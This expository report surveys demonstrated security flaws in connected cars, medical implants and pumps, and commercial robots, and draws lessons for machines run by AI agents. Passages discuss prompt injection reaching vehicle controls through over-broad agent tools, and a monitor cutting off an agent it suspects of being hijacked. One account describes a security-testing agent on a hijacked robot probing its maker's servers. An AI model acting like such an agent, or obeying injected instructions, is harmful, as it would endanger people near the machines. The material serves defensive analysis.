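Attacking the car itself takes a lot of work. Valasek and Miller spent a year finding out which messages controlled the Ford and the Toyota. But a carmaker with a phone app has already built commands that work on all its connected cars. An attacker who can send commands through the carmaker's server does not need to know how the brakes or the CAN bus work, or to own a car.

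In June 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers found that they could register themselves as a dealer on a Kia website. They could then assign other people's cars to themselves, because the server checked that a request came from a registered dealer but not that the dealer had any business with the car. From a car's number plate, they could locate, lock, unlock and start it in about half a minute, whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's online service. The flaw affected millions of cars, including most models sold in the United States since about 2013. Kia finished fixing it in August, and the researchers published their account in September.

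That November, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website that Subaru employees used to manage connected cars. The site let them reset an employee's password without proving who they were, and it enforced its second login step only in the visitor's browser. They could then start, stop, lock, unlock and locate Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also see where a car had been over the past year, to within five metres. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and the researchers made it public in January 2025.

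The two worked together again in July 2026, on a large carmaker that Shah (2026) does not name in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*. Shah owns one of its cars and began by finding out which servers his phone contacted when it unlocked the doors. This led him to an administration tool, labelled as a test system, that anyone on the internet could open. Many of its functions required only keys that the company had left in the web page's code, which every visitor's browser downloads. The researchers could find an owner's account from the car's number plate.

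The tool could add a second user to an owner's account but could not send commands to a car. To send commands, they needed the token that the phone app receives after its owner logs in, so they spent another two weeks on the system that issues tokens. In the company's web code they found an administrator's login for that system. The login was meant for a test environment, but they suspected from what they had seen so far that it would also work on the real system. The company had put a filter in front of the token system to block outsiders from its sensitive functions, but the filter had gaps. Shah thinks the company probably knew that the system was fragile and had a business reason for leaving it on the internet.

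Anyone who can issue tokens can impersonate any customer, unless the car also requires a private-key signature, as Tesla's newer cars do. Similarly, if a machine or its server requires only an AI agent's token, an intruder who breaks into the service that issues the tokens can operate every machine that any of its agents can, without having to deceive an AI model.

Shah says his background is in websites, not hardware. This may explain part of the shift to servers. Miller complained in 2019 that few others were doing research like his because it was so hard to get started. Far more people know how to test a website, and some of the faults they have found in carmakers' servers could occur in any online shop.

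### An alarm that owners did not ask for

In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported a flaw in KARR, a car alarm that dealers install under the dashboard. Dealers in Southern California used the device to manage the cars on their lots, then offered it to buyers as a paid extra. If the buyer declined, it stayed in the car and remained active. KPBS's *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system affecting millions of SoCal* (2026) quotes Aaron Schulman, the computer scientist who led the work, as saying that about half of the people who have the device don't know it.

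A phone controls the alarm over Bluetooth, and every unit used the same secret key, so once the researchers had worked out the key for one, they had it for all. From up to five yards away, they could lock or unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the lights, or prevent the car from starting, but they could not stop a running engine. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems* (2026) reports that the study counted at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles, and that further analysis raised the estimate to at least 2.2 million. Several hundred thousand have left Southern California through resale, some for Canada and Japan.

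The short range limits an attacker less than it seems, because the alarms constantly broadcast Bluetooth signals and public databases record where people's phones have picked them up. A thief could look up the location of a vulnerable car and then walk to it. Checkoway and colleagues had predicted something close to this.

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, examined six such systems and found three robust, so good security was possible in this kind of product. The researchers told KARR's makers about the flaw in January 2025. The company took some early steps to reduce the risk but did not release new firmware until July 20, 2026. Owners have to install it themselves through an app, and they often don't know that they have the device. Removing the device means opening the dashboard and cutting wires. The company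 told DeGeurin (2026), for *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, that it had not seen anyone use the flaw to break into or steal a car.

To prevent similar flaws, the researchers recommend requiring someone to press a button inside the car before a new phone can connect. Checkoway and colleagues, some of them at the same university, had made nearly the same recommendation for Bluetooth in 2011. The button is a simple form of local authorization, because a stranger outside a locked car can't press it, however good their software is.

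### How many cars, and how much of each

The attacks differ both in how many cars they could reach and in how much of a car they could control.

| Attack | Cars within reach | Strongest effects shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed car, 2010 | The one with the cable plugged in | Engine and individual brakes |
| Unnamed sedan, 2011 | One model, by phone from any distance | All computer-controlled systems, including engine and brakes |
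| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Hundreds of thousands across the United States | Transmission at highway speed; engine, brakes and steering at low speed |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Cars whose browser opened a malicious page | Brakes of a moving car |
| Kia, 2024 | Millions | Locks, engine start and location |
| Subaru, 2024 | Connected cars in three countries | Locks, engine start and stop, and a year of locations |
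| KARR alarm, 2026 | About 2.2 million, from five yards away | Locks, horn, lights, and keeping a parked car from starting |

The attacks on servers reached far more cars than the attacks on Teslas or Jeeps, but nobody used them to steer or brake a car. The intruders could send only the commands that the carmaker had already made available for remote use. Miller, Valasek and the Keen team could send commands they wrote themselves because they had replaced the firmware of the part that was supposed to restrict such commands.

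This pattern comes from only a handful of demonstrations and may not hold generally. The attacks of 2011 and 2015 had both wide reach and deep control. Labour was the main limit on their spread, because an attacker would have to repeat much of the work for each new model, whereas a flaw in a server can expose everything a brand sells. The effects of a server attack are not trivial either, since a year of someone's location records is more useful to a stalker than control of minor functions such as the windscreen wipers.

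If a carmaker adds remote parking to its app, an intruder in its server may be able to move cars as well as unlock them. Carmakers also often send firmware through the same servers. None of the researchers who broke into these servers reported sending altered firmware to a car, but an attacker who managed it could control as many cars as the Kia attack reached, as fully as Miller and Valasek controlled one Jeep. Code signing would be the main obstacle, provided the carmaker did not keep the signing key on the compromised server.

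A company that connects an AI agent to its vehicles makes the same two choices, often without treating them as security decisions. An agent that works through the customer app can only do what the app allows, even if an attacker completely deceives it. If engineers give it diagnostic or update tools because those are more useful, a successful prompt injection could reach the brakes. If the agent has one account for a whole fleet, a single mistake could affect every vehicle in it. Separate credentials for each vehicle would limit the mistake to one.

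## Demonstrated attacks on medical devices

Securing a medical device is harder than securing a car, because the security measures can themselves injure someone. If a heart implant locks out a doctor it doesn't recognize, the patient could die, while a car that rejects an unknown phone only inconveniences its owner. Repairs are also riskier, because a failed software update can stop a pacemaker, and replacing a pacemaker takes surgery.

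### The defibrillator and the emergency doctor

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust the implant by radio, using a computer called a programmer. In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues, computer scientists working with a cardiologist, published an attack on a Medtronic defibrillator in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*. With the defibrillator on a laboratory bench, they recorded its radio exchanges with a programmer, then used their own radio equipment to imitate the programmer.

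*Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) reports that an attacker could use the defibrillator's radio link to read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the device's treatments, and induce fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping properly. Doctors have legitimate uses for all of these functions. For example, they induce fibrillation to test whether a newly implanted defibrillator works. But the device had no authentication, so it acted on correctly formatted commands without any proof that they came from a doctor's programmer.

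The attack worked from a few centimetres away, on one model. The team withheld the details needed to repeat it. The tests did not involve a patient.

One defence is to give approved programmers a secret key and have the implant ignore everyone else, but this could lock out an emergency doctor who needs to read the implant's settings or switch it off at once. If the patient has collapsed far from home, the doctor won't have the key, and the patient may be unconscious. Checking keys also uses the implant's battery, so an attacker could drain it by repeatedly sending false keys.

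Halperin and colleagues proposed defences that draw their power from the incoming radio signal instead of the implant's battery. One checks a programmer's key. Another only makes a sound to alert the patient that someone is communicating with the implant. The researchers buried a prototype in bacon and ground beef, as a stand-in for a human chest, and could still hear it. The sound blocks neither emergency doctors nor attackers, and it doesn't help a patient who is asleep.

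Denning and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2008 attack, proposed that patients wear a device such as a bracelet. While the bracelet is present, the implant accepts commands only from approved programmers. In an emergency, a doctor can remove the bracelet so that the implant accepts any programmer. But an attacker can make the bracelet seem absent by jamming its signal. The Armatix pistol's radio watch had a similar weakness.

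Patients can also have an implant's wireless features turned off. Doctors did this to US Vice President Dick Cheney's heart implant in 2007 to prevent an attack, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. Without the wireless link, though, doctors lose the remote monitoring that can reveal an irregular rhythm or a failing battery between visits.

Machines run by AI agents also need emergency access, since a bystander may have to stop a robot whose operator is elsewhere. This access is often easier to provide safely for a robot than for a pacemaker, because anyone can be given a stop button if stopping the robot is safe, while stopping a pacemaker endangers a patient who depends on it.

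### The insulin pumps that patients wanted open

In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at the Black Hat conference that he could change the settings of his own insulin pump by radio if he knew its serial number. That October Barnaby Jack, then at the security company McAfee, showed that he could take control of a nearby Medtronic pump without knowing its serial number beforehand and make it release all its insulin. Neither demonstration harmed a patient.

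A pump's serial number is a poor credential because it identifies the device but does not show that the sender of a command has any right to control it.

Medtronic recalled the affected pumps almost eight years later, in June 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) warned that someone nearby could make a pump deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it, either of which can be life-threatening. Medtronic could not update the pumps, so it offered replacements. About 4,000 patients in the United States needed one, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker. It advised patients waiting for a replacement to keep their pumps' serial numbers private and to cancel any dose they had not asked for.

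Wired reported that security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts had built a phone app that could make one of these pumps give a potentially fatal overdose, and had shown it to FDA officials earlier that month. They built it because they thought their earlier warnings had not led to enough action.

Some patients did not want Medtronic to close the radio link because they used it to automate their insulin delivery. People with type 1 diabetes normally have to adjust their insulin day and night. Around 2013, Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and Ben West began connecting a glucose sensor and a small computer to an old Medtronic pump. Every few minutes, their program read the patient's glucose level, predicted how it would change and adjusted the pump's delivery rate. They published the design as OpenAPS in 2015, before any company sold a comparable automated system in the United States.

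People could build their own systems with the pump only because it accepted commands from equipment that Medtronic had not approved. Medtronic blocked these commands in later firmware, so patients looked for second-hand pumps with older versions. On two popular models, the FDA's recall covered only software version 2.4A or lower, the same versions that worked in home-built systems. Following the FDA's advice to connect the pumps only to Medtronic devices and software would have ended their use in these systems.

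Good evidence shows that such systems help patients. In a trial that Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published in 2022, 97 people used either an open-source automated system or an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. After six months, the automated group spent about 14 percentage points more of the day within the target glucose range. The trial used a different pump, so it is evidence for automated dosing in general, not for Medtronic's open radio link.

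In HealthDay's *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (2019), diabetes specialist Joel Zonszein said that home-made systems could also be at risk because people share the instructions online. The weakness was in the pumps, and Radcliffe and Jack had demonstrated it before OpenAPS existed, though the published work probably made the pumps' radio commands easier to learn.

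The builders of OpenAPS planned for mistakes in their own software. OpenAPS set each delivery rate for a limited time, usually half an hour. If the computer crashed or lost its connection, the pump returned to the rate the patient and doctor had programmed once that time ran out. This protected patients against a faulty controller, but not against a stranger who could change the pump's settings.

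A pump can support outside software without accepting commands from anyone nearby. For example, it can require the owner to approve each controller and then check that controller's key. In 2019 the FDA created a category for pumps designed to work with other companies' products, and in 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, which grew out of an app built by patients. Makers of other machines may face similar pressure to support outside software as people start to use AI agents. If a company offers no secure way to connect an agent, some owners will use an insecure one, and they may then resist a security fix that closes it.

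Medtronic's next generation of pumps, the MiniMed 600, had a similar but smaller weakness. In September 2022 the FDA warned that someone nearby could gain access to one of these pumps, but only while the owner was pairing it with another device.

### How Medtronic's programmers received updates

Rios and Butts also examined Medtronic's CareLink programmers, which doctors use to adjust heart implants. At Black Hat in August 2018, they showed that they could install altered software on a programmer, which could then change the therapy an implant delivered. A hospital uses the same programmer for many patients, so one compromised machine could affect all of them. Checkoway and colleagues had found the same danger in the diagnostic device that mechanics plugged into one car after another.

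The programmers downloaded updates over the internet through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that should have led only to Medtronic. According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026), they did not check that they were using the VPN before downloading an update. They also lacked code signing.

Other pacemaker makers had similar problems to Medtronic's. Rios's company WhiteScope studied the four largest makers of pacemaker systems in 2017, and he said all four had programmers "struggling with updates", according to FDAnews' *Cardiac Devices Pose Cybersecurity Challenges, Study Finds*. The study also found passwords written permanently into the software.

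Medtronic initially considered its existing protections sufficient. In October 2018 it blocked the programmers from its update network, which affected about 34,000 machines, according to Reuters. After that, a Medtronic representative had to bring each update on a USB drive. The FDA knew of no patient harmed through the flaw.

Tesla had responded to a similar problem by adding code signing and keeping its remote updates. Medtronic's response was quicker to put in place and removed the route that Rios and Butts had used, but it slowed future security patches. That tradeoff is probably reasonable for a computer that stays in a clinic the manufacturer visits regularly, but it would be a poor one for a million cars.

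Blocking the network did not secure the radio link between implants and the devices that program them. In March 2019 the FDA warned that Medtronic's system for communicating with many of its heart implants had no encryption, authentication or authorization. Halperin and colleagues had published their attack on one of the company's defibrillators 11 years earlier. The FDA still advised patients to keep using the implants, but to get home monitors only from their healthcare providers.

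### Abbott's pacemaker update

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report on flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. The security company MedSec had found the flaws, and the two companies had arranged to profit if St. Jude's share price fell. This gave them a reason to exaggerate, but US regulators later confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities. Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017 and patched its home monitors within days, but didn't patch the pacemakers until August.

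The Abbott pacemakers had authentication, but someone nearby could bypass it and send commands. They also didn't limit how often a radio signal could wake them, so repeated signals could drain the battery. ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government advisory, stated that an attack would require a high level of skill. Abbott's new firmware limited the wake-up signals and commands that a pacemaker would accept by radio.

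About 465,000 people in the United States had one of these pacemakers. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) explains that the "recall" meant a visit to a clinic, not the removal of the implant. A doctor or technician held a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes while the new firmware loaded and the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute.

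The Register's *Pacemaker patch passes probe by Food and Drug Administration* (2017) quotes the FDA's published rates of problems with earlier updates. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 patients.

| Problem during the update | Rate | Expected cases among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The pacemaker reloads its old firmware | 0.161% | About 750 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
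| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Nobody knew of a patient harmed by an attack on one of these pacemakers, so some doctors thought the update was the greater danger. Bruce Lerman, chief of cardiology at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Fox Business, that the update was "not really a risk we're willing to take at this point". Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital put a patient's chance of being hacked at "one in a billion". John Mandrola, a cardiologist in Louisville, discussed the update only if a patient asked about it.

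Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA disagreed. She called the vulnerabilities an "unacceptable" risk and warned doctors not to assume that hacking was too unlikely to justify the update.

If a complete failure during the update and a successful attack were equally bad, the update would make sense for any patient whose chance of such an attack over the life of the pacemaker was above about 1 in 33,000. No good evidence showed whether the real chance was above or below that. Zweibel's number was a guess, and past experience is a weak guide to attacks because they depend on what people decide to do. An attacker would also have to be close to the victim and, as with the rifle, would have simpler ways to do harm.

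Harm from the update is less serious than harm from an attack, however, because it would happen in a clinic, where staff can respond, while an attack could happen anywhere. Abbott also recommended that patients who depended on their pacemakers get the update somewhere with backup pacing equipment. The difference favours updating, as long as clinics follow that advice.

The published rates were also uncertain. *Pacemaker Incident Provides Important Lessons for Future Device Security Updates* (Black, 2017) describes a commentary by Daniel Kramer and Kevin Fu, who pointed out that the true rate might remain unknown until doctors had updated tens of thousands of devices. They recommended trying such updates at a few clinics first. They also worried that a doctor could start the update without understanding the risk, because the programmer presented it as an alert and required only a single click.

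By October 2017 the FDA had received at least 12 reports of pacemakers malfunctioning during the update, none involving serious harm. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) covers about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. Complications followed about 130 of them, or 0.032%. Most of these patients felt discomfort from the backup rhythm, but about 16 needed further surgery. Abbott had an interest in reporting low numbers, but its results are broadly consistent with the FDA's warning that serious failures would occur, though rarely.

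Abbott's instructions also describe a useful interlock. If the programmer detects that the patient's heart is beating very fast, it does not offer the update, because a defibrillator cannot give a shock while its firmware is loading. The interlock therefore stops an authorized doctor from installing genuine software when the patient's condition makes it the wrong time.

Only about a quarter of the active devices had received the update by September 2019, and this led to a problem few people seem to have expected. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) summarizes a case report by Qian, Channels and colleagues about a woman whose Abbott defibrillator shocked her twice without any warning symptoms. Her home monitor had the new security software, which Abbott had installed remotely on nearly all monitors, but her defibrillator still had the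 old firmware. Only a clinic could update it, and nobody had, although she often went in for device checks.

The monitor and the defibrillator had connected and disconnected several times in quick succession. The defibrillator's software classified this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode, in which it would shock any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute. The woman had a known condition that sometimes raised her heart rate above 150 without requiring a shock. Backup mode did not record her heart rhythm, so her doctors could only infer that this was probably the cause. They restored her settings and updated the firmware, and she went home.

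So a defence against attackers probably caused these shocks when no attacker was present. Almost three-quarters of the affected Abbott defibrillators had the same combination of new monitor software and old firmware. The Jeep could safely switch off automatic parking when it detected conflicting messages, but the defibrillator had no function it could safely switch off. A monitor that cuts off an AI agent when it suspects prompt injection has the same problem if the agent is halfway through moving something heavy. False alarms will probably be far more common than attacks.

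### Hospital pumps and patient monitors

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein, and many are connected to a hospital's network. In May 2015 the FDA warned that an intruder could change the dose on two models of Hospira's LifeCare pump. That July, Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could also access its Symbiq pump through a hospital's network, according to the list of alerts in the FDA's *Cybersecurity*. The FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq, the first time it had given that advice because of a cybersecurity flaw. It did not know of any patients who had been harmed.

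Hospitals could disconnect the pumps from the network until they had replacements, but the network delivered each pump's drug library, a list of drugs and dose limits that helps nurses avoid mistakes. The FDA warned that staff would then have to update the libraries by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes errors more likely.

In August 2021 researchers at McAfee reported that an attacker on a hospital network could get into the communication module of a B. Braun infusion pump and change settings that determined how much of a drug the pump delivered. The part that controlled the pumping did not check where the new settings came from. It refused changes while delivering a drug, so an attacker would have had to act between treatments, and the patient would have received the wrong dose at the next one. B. Braun had released software that addressed the flaws, and neither the company nor the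 researchers knew of an attack on a patient.

The B. Braun pump itself blocked changes while in use, but this protected only the treatment already under way. The attacks on the pump and the TrackingPoint rifle both worked by changing a stored value, so the user could follow the correct procedure and still get the wrong result.

Software changes cannot fix every fault. In December 2021 the FDA reported vulnerabilities in Fresenius Kabi's Agilia Connect infusion system, and the company found that about 1,200 pumps needed hardware changes.

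Doctors and nurses decide on treatment partly from what patient monitors display, although the monitors don't physically act on the patient. On January 30, 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made monitor that other companies also sell under their own names. CISA found that the monitor's software contained a fixed internet address belonging to a university. The monitor could send patient data to that address. It could also download files from there and replace its own software with them without checking them.

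CISA called this a backdoor, a hidden way around a device's normal access controls. It argued that the function could not be an ordinary update system because it did not check the files or track versions. Researchers at the security company Claroty later examined the monitor and concluded that careless design was more likely. The manual openly listed the address, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to their own central computer, and the update function ran only if someone pressed a button while the monitor was starting.

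Claroty's evidence that the manual lists the address makes a deliberate backdoor less likely, because people who plant one don't usually document it. Anyone who controlled the computer at that address could still have received patients' data, whatever the designers intended. No patch was available at the time, so the FDA told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks, and to stop using them altogether if they needed the remote features. The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths.

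### What the absence of known victims means

Menon counted 18 FDA cybersecurity notices between June 2013 and January 2025 and rated the vulnerabilities in 17 of them as highly severe. The FDA says it knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in any of the cases on its list, and of no device in clinical use that anyone deliberately targeted. These findings are compatible because severity ratings describe what an attacker could do.

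Some attacks could go unnoticed. An overdose caused by an attacker might look like the patient's mistake, and a doctor treating it would have little reason to suspect a radio signal. But 15 years after Radcliffe's demonstration, it seems unlikely that many attacks have gone unnoticed.

Halperin and colleagues reprogrammed a heart implant in a laboratory in 2008, so the cardiologist Dhanunjaya Lakkireddy was wrong when he told the cardiology magazine DAIC (2018) that there was "no evidence" that anyone could do this. He argued more convincingly that malicious software was more likely to disrupt a whole hospital network than to change one person's implant.

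The Contec warning was still the newest on the FDA's list in September 2026, but other notices have continued to appear. In March CISA (2026) updated an advisory on two WHILL electric wheelchairs. The chairs accepted Bluetooth connections without authentication, a flaw CISA first described in December 2025, so someone nearby could have driven them. In May CISA (2026) updated two advisories on Medtronic's MyCareLink home monitors. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a November recall of medical imaging software that exposed patients' records but did not control any machine.

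Ordinary faults have injured far more people than attacks have. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported that Tandem Diabetes was recalling certain insulin pumps. Their alarm, meant to protect patients from a blocked tube, went off when there was no blockage, and the pumps stopped delivering insulin until the user responded. By late October the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

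## Demonstrated attacks on robots

Commercial robots depend on the same kinds of radios, phone apps, servers and update systems as cars and insulin pumps, and researchers have found many of the same faults in the robots. Many robots now also take commands from AI models, and at least one humanoid has a built-in chat assistant.

A separate program usually sits between the AI model that directs a robot and the robot's motors, so someone who controls the computer running that program can bypass the model. The researchers who took over robots in 2025 and 2026 did not need to deceive the model or have any access to it, and training it to refuse harmful requests would not have stopped any of their attacks.

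### One key for every humanoid

Much of the published work concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and relatively cheap humanoids. Researchers probably focus on its machines partly because they are common in universities.

In an early case, a remote-access service run by another company gave access to an older Unitree robot model. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), US congressman John Moolenaar called this an "intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". Unitree replied that its newer models were unaffected. It said hackers had illegally obtained the service's management key and used it to change data and programs on a user's machine, so even by the company's account, a key held outside the robot was enough to reprogram it.

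Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a newer machine, Unitree's G1 humanoid. Owners connect the G1 to their Wi-Fi by sending it setup messages over Bluetooth. Every unit protected these messages with the same built-in key and did not properly check their contents, so anyone nearby who knew the key could take full control of the robot's computer. The flaw also affected several other Unitree humanoids and robot dogs. Jorge Pena Queralta, a robotics expert interviewed by the Swiss university ZHAW, described the attacker as someone in the same room.

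Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He also said in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few owners could do.

The team also recorded ten minutes of the G1's outgoing data in September 2025. Every five minutes, without notifying its operator, the robot sent a status report to servers that the researchers identified as Chinese. The reports covered the battery, the robot's orientation, each joint's torque and temperature, and which functions were switched on.

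The paper also calls the robot a "trojan horse" for surveillance, but the evidence for that is weaker. The G1 has cameras and microphones, and its parts exchange data without encryption, so anyone on the same local network can listen in, as Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* explains. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could not confirm that the robot sent sound or pictures to the servers. They measured about one megabit per second on the main connection, thousands of times more than a 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes would need. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The figure may have been a brief peak, or the robot may have been sending other data too.

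In another experiment, the researchers installed their own security-testing AI agent on the robot. The agent listed the servers the robot was connected to and tried to log in to one anonymously, but failed. It then prepared to log in with the robot's credentials, but the researchers held off on that step for ethical reasons.

The experiment shows that a hijacked robot can run an agent that looks for ways to attack its maker's systems, but not that such an attack would succeed. Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's company, developed the agent and so had an interest in the paper's conclusion that robots need AI-based defences of this kind. The authors called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, robots that have been studied less closely may be less secure.

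### Programs for a robot dog

In October 2025 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme and a colleague known as Ruikai bought a Go2, Unitree's robot dog, and found a serious flaw two days after it arrived. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, explains that the robot could run small programs sent over its internal network without checking who had sent them, and that such a program could take full control of its computer. The control units on a car's CAN bus similarly accept messages from one another without checking the sender.

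Unitree asked the pair to try the attack on newer firmware. It failed because the newer version hid the messages they had used. On the same day, they found another way to reach the same faulty code, which Unitree had not repaired. Unitree's phone app stores ready-made actions for the robot, and when the pair altered the stored copies, the robot ran the altered versions. They also tied their program to a button on the robot's handheld controller, so the program stayed in place and an ordinary button press would start it.

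Unitree confirmed both flaws in November and opened a formal programme for reporting vulnerabilities that month. Meanwhile, a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted a link on X to the pair's confidential report, probably by mistake. The pair had given that link only to Unitree. The company released new firmware in February 2026 and tightened its review of programs that users upload to its online marketplace. A tampered program there could otherwise have reached robots whose owners had never met the attacker.

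Laflamme expects the first flaw to remain in the education version of the Go2 because its buyers want to program the robot themselves. As with the insulin pumps that patients wanted open, the robot could still require its owner to approve each outside computer.

### A key for each humanoid

Laflamme then spent about three months on the education version of the G1 and published the results in August 2026. By then each robot had its own key, which should have fixed the problem Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had found.

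The robot still accepted the first setup messages from any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing. It answered with its key in encrypted form, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. But the service decrypted the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether the robot belonged to that account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The key gave access to the robot's Wi-Fi settings, where another flaw let Laflamme take over the computer that controls the robot's movement.

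Kia's dealer website had a similar flaw. Giving each machine its own key offers little protection if a server sends that key to any customer who requests it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the entry for this attack in a Spanish government database, accurately classifies it as missing authentication on the robot, but that classification does not mention the fault in the cloud.

Laflamme found a separate way into the G1, through its chat assistant, which accepts files to use as background knowledge. The program that saved the files barely checked them, so someone on the robot's network could take full control. The attack used an AI feature but did not depend on how the AI model interpreted the files.

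A hijacked G1 could also attack another G1 within Bluetooth range. Laflamme demonstrated this with two robots in one room. His test does not show that the attack would spread through a warehouse, where robots may be too far apart, switched off or running different firmware.

The possible physical effects are also partly inferred. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), Laflamme lists what an intruder could do, including disabling collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Control of the movement computer makes this plausible, but he did not report a test in which the robot hit anything.

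Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him $5,000 for the two attacks. The check protected robots without any action by their owners, but anyone who already had a robot's key could still use it, and preventing that required a repair to the robot itself. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released firmware on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not verified this.

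### An operator locked out

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a robot dog made by the American company Ghost Robotics. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published two sets of flaws in it.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that the robot did not authenticate commands from its control tablet. An attacker could record genuine commands, then pose as the tablet and send others. The robot could receive commands over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi.

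INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three more flaws, all involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. First, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its emergency stop. Having to join the Wi-Fi gave limited protection, at least in the earlier version, because the 2025 researchers had found the network's credentials inside the app.

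Another flaw let a second controller connect while the real operator was using the robot. The intruder needed a modified copy of the app and gained only partial control, but could watch the live video. The operator stayed connected and received no sign of the intruder.

The third flaw let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator, take over and keep the operator from regaining control. The Jeep's driver still had a steering wheel and the TrackingPoint shooter still had a trigger, but the operator of a walking robot may be some distance away with only a tablet.

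A common precaution is to make a robot stop when it loses contact with its operator. This helps if the radio fails, but not if an impostor takes over, because the robot still receives commands and so doesn't stop. To detect the impostor, it would have to verify who is sending them. An emergency stop that depends on the same network also fails during a takeover. A button on the robot's body or a separate, authenticated radio link would avoid this.

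The same precautions are necessary when an AI agent operates the robot. A person may see the robot walk the wrong way, but an agent that monitors it only through the robot's own cameras depends on a connection the attacker controls.

INCIBE reported no fix for either set of flaws, and in December Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported no known fix for the 2026 set. Ghost Robotics may have given military customers fixes without announcing them. INCIBE's notices list no known use of the flaws by attackers. They also give few details of the researchers' tests, so they show which checks were missing more clearly than how the robot would behave during a takeover.

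### One vacuum's certificate

Robot vacuums are much less dangerous than humanoids, but companies sell far more of them. In July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 reported that an attacker could use one Shark vacuum to command others.

Each vacuum used its own digital certificate to identify itself to Shark's cloud service, which runs on Amazon's servers. The service was supposed to limit each vacuum to its own messages, but anyone with one vacuum's certificate could read and send messages for any Shark device in the same Amazon region, a geographical group of data centres, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026).

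The researcher tokay0 had to take one vacuum apart to extract its certificate, but could then use the certificate over the internet to run commands on a second vacuum of a different model and steer it. An intruder could also get a vacuum's stored map of the home, its Wi-Fi password and, on some models, live video. According to CyberInsider, tokay0 owned both machines. An attacker would have needed to know or guess each target's serial number.

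Unlike TrackingPoint's rifles and the KARR alarms, Shark's robot vacuums did not share keys, but a credential extracted from one still exposed the others. In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

News reports gave large numbers for the Shark flaw, which are easy to misread as counts of hacked machines. Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw network messages from 1,517,605 devices, counted by serial number. Of these, 673,816 sent a reply suggesting that they supported the command feature used in the attack, so the second number is an estimate of possible targets. The only vacuum that tokay0 is known to have taken over through the cloud was the researcher's own.

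It is also unclear how many vacuums had a certificate that could command others. One vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, and Malwarebytes quotes the researcher as saying that the affected certificates were hard to count. But an attacker would have needed only one such certificate. There may have been more than 673,816 possible targets, since the count covered only one day and one region.

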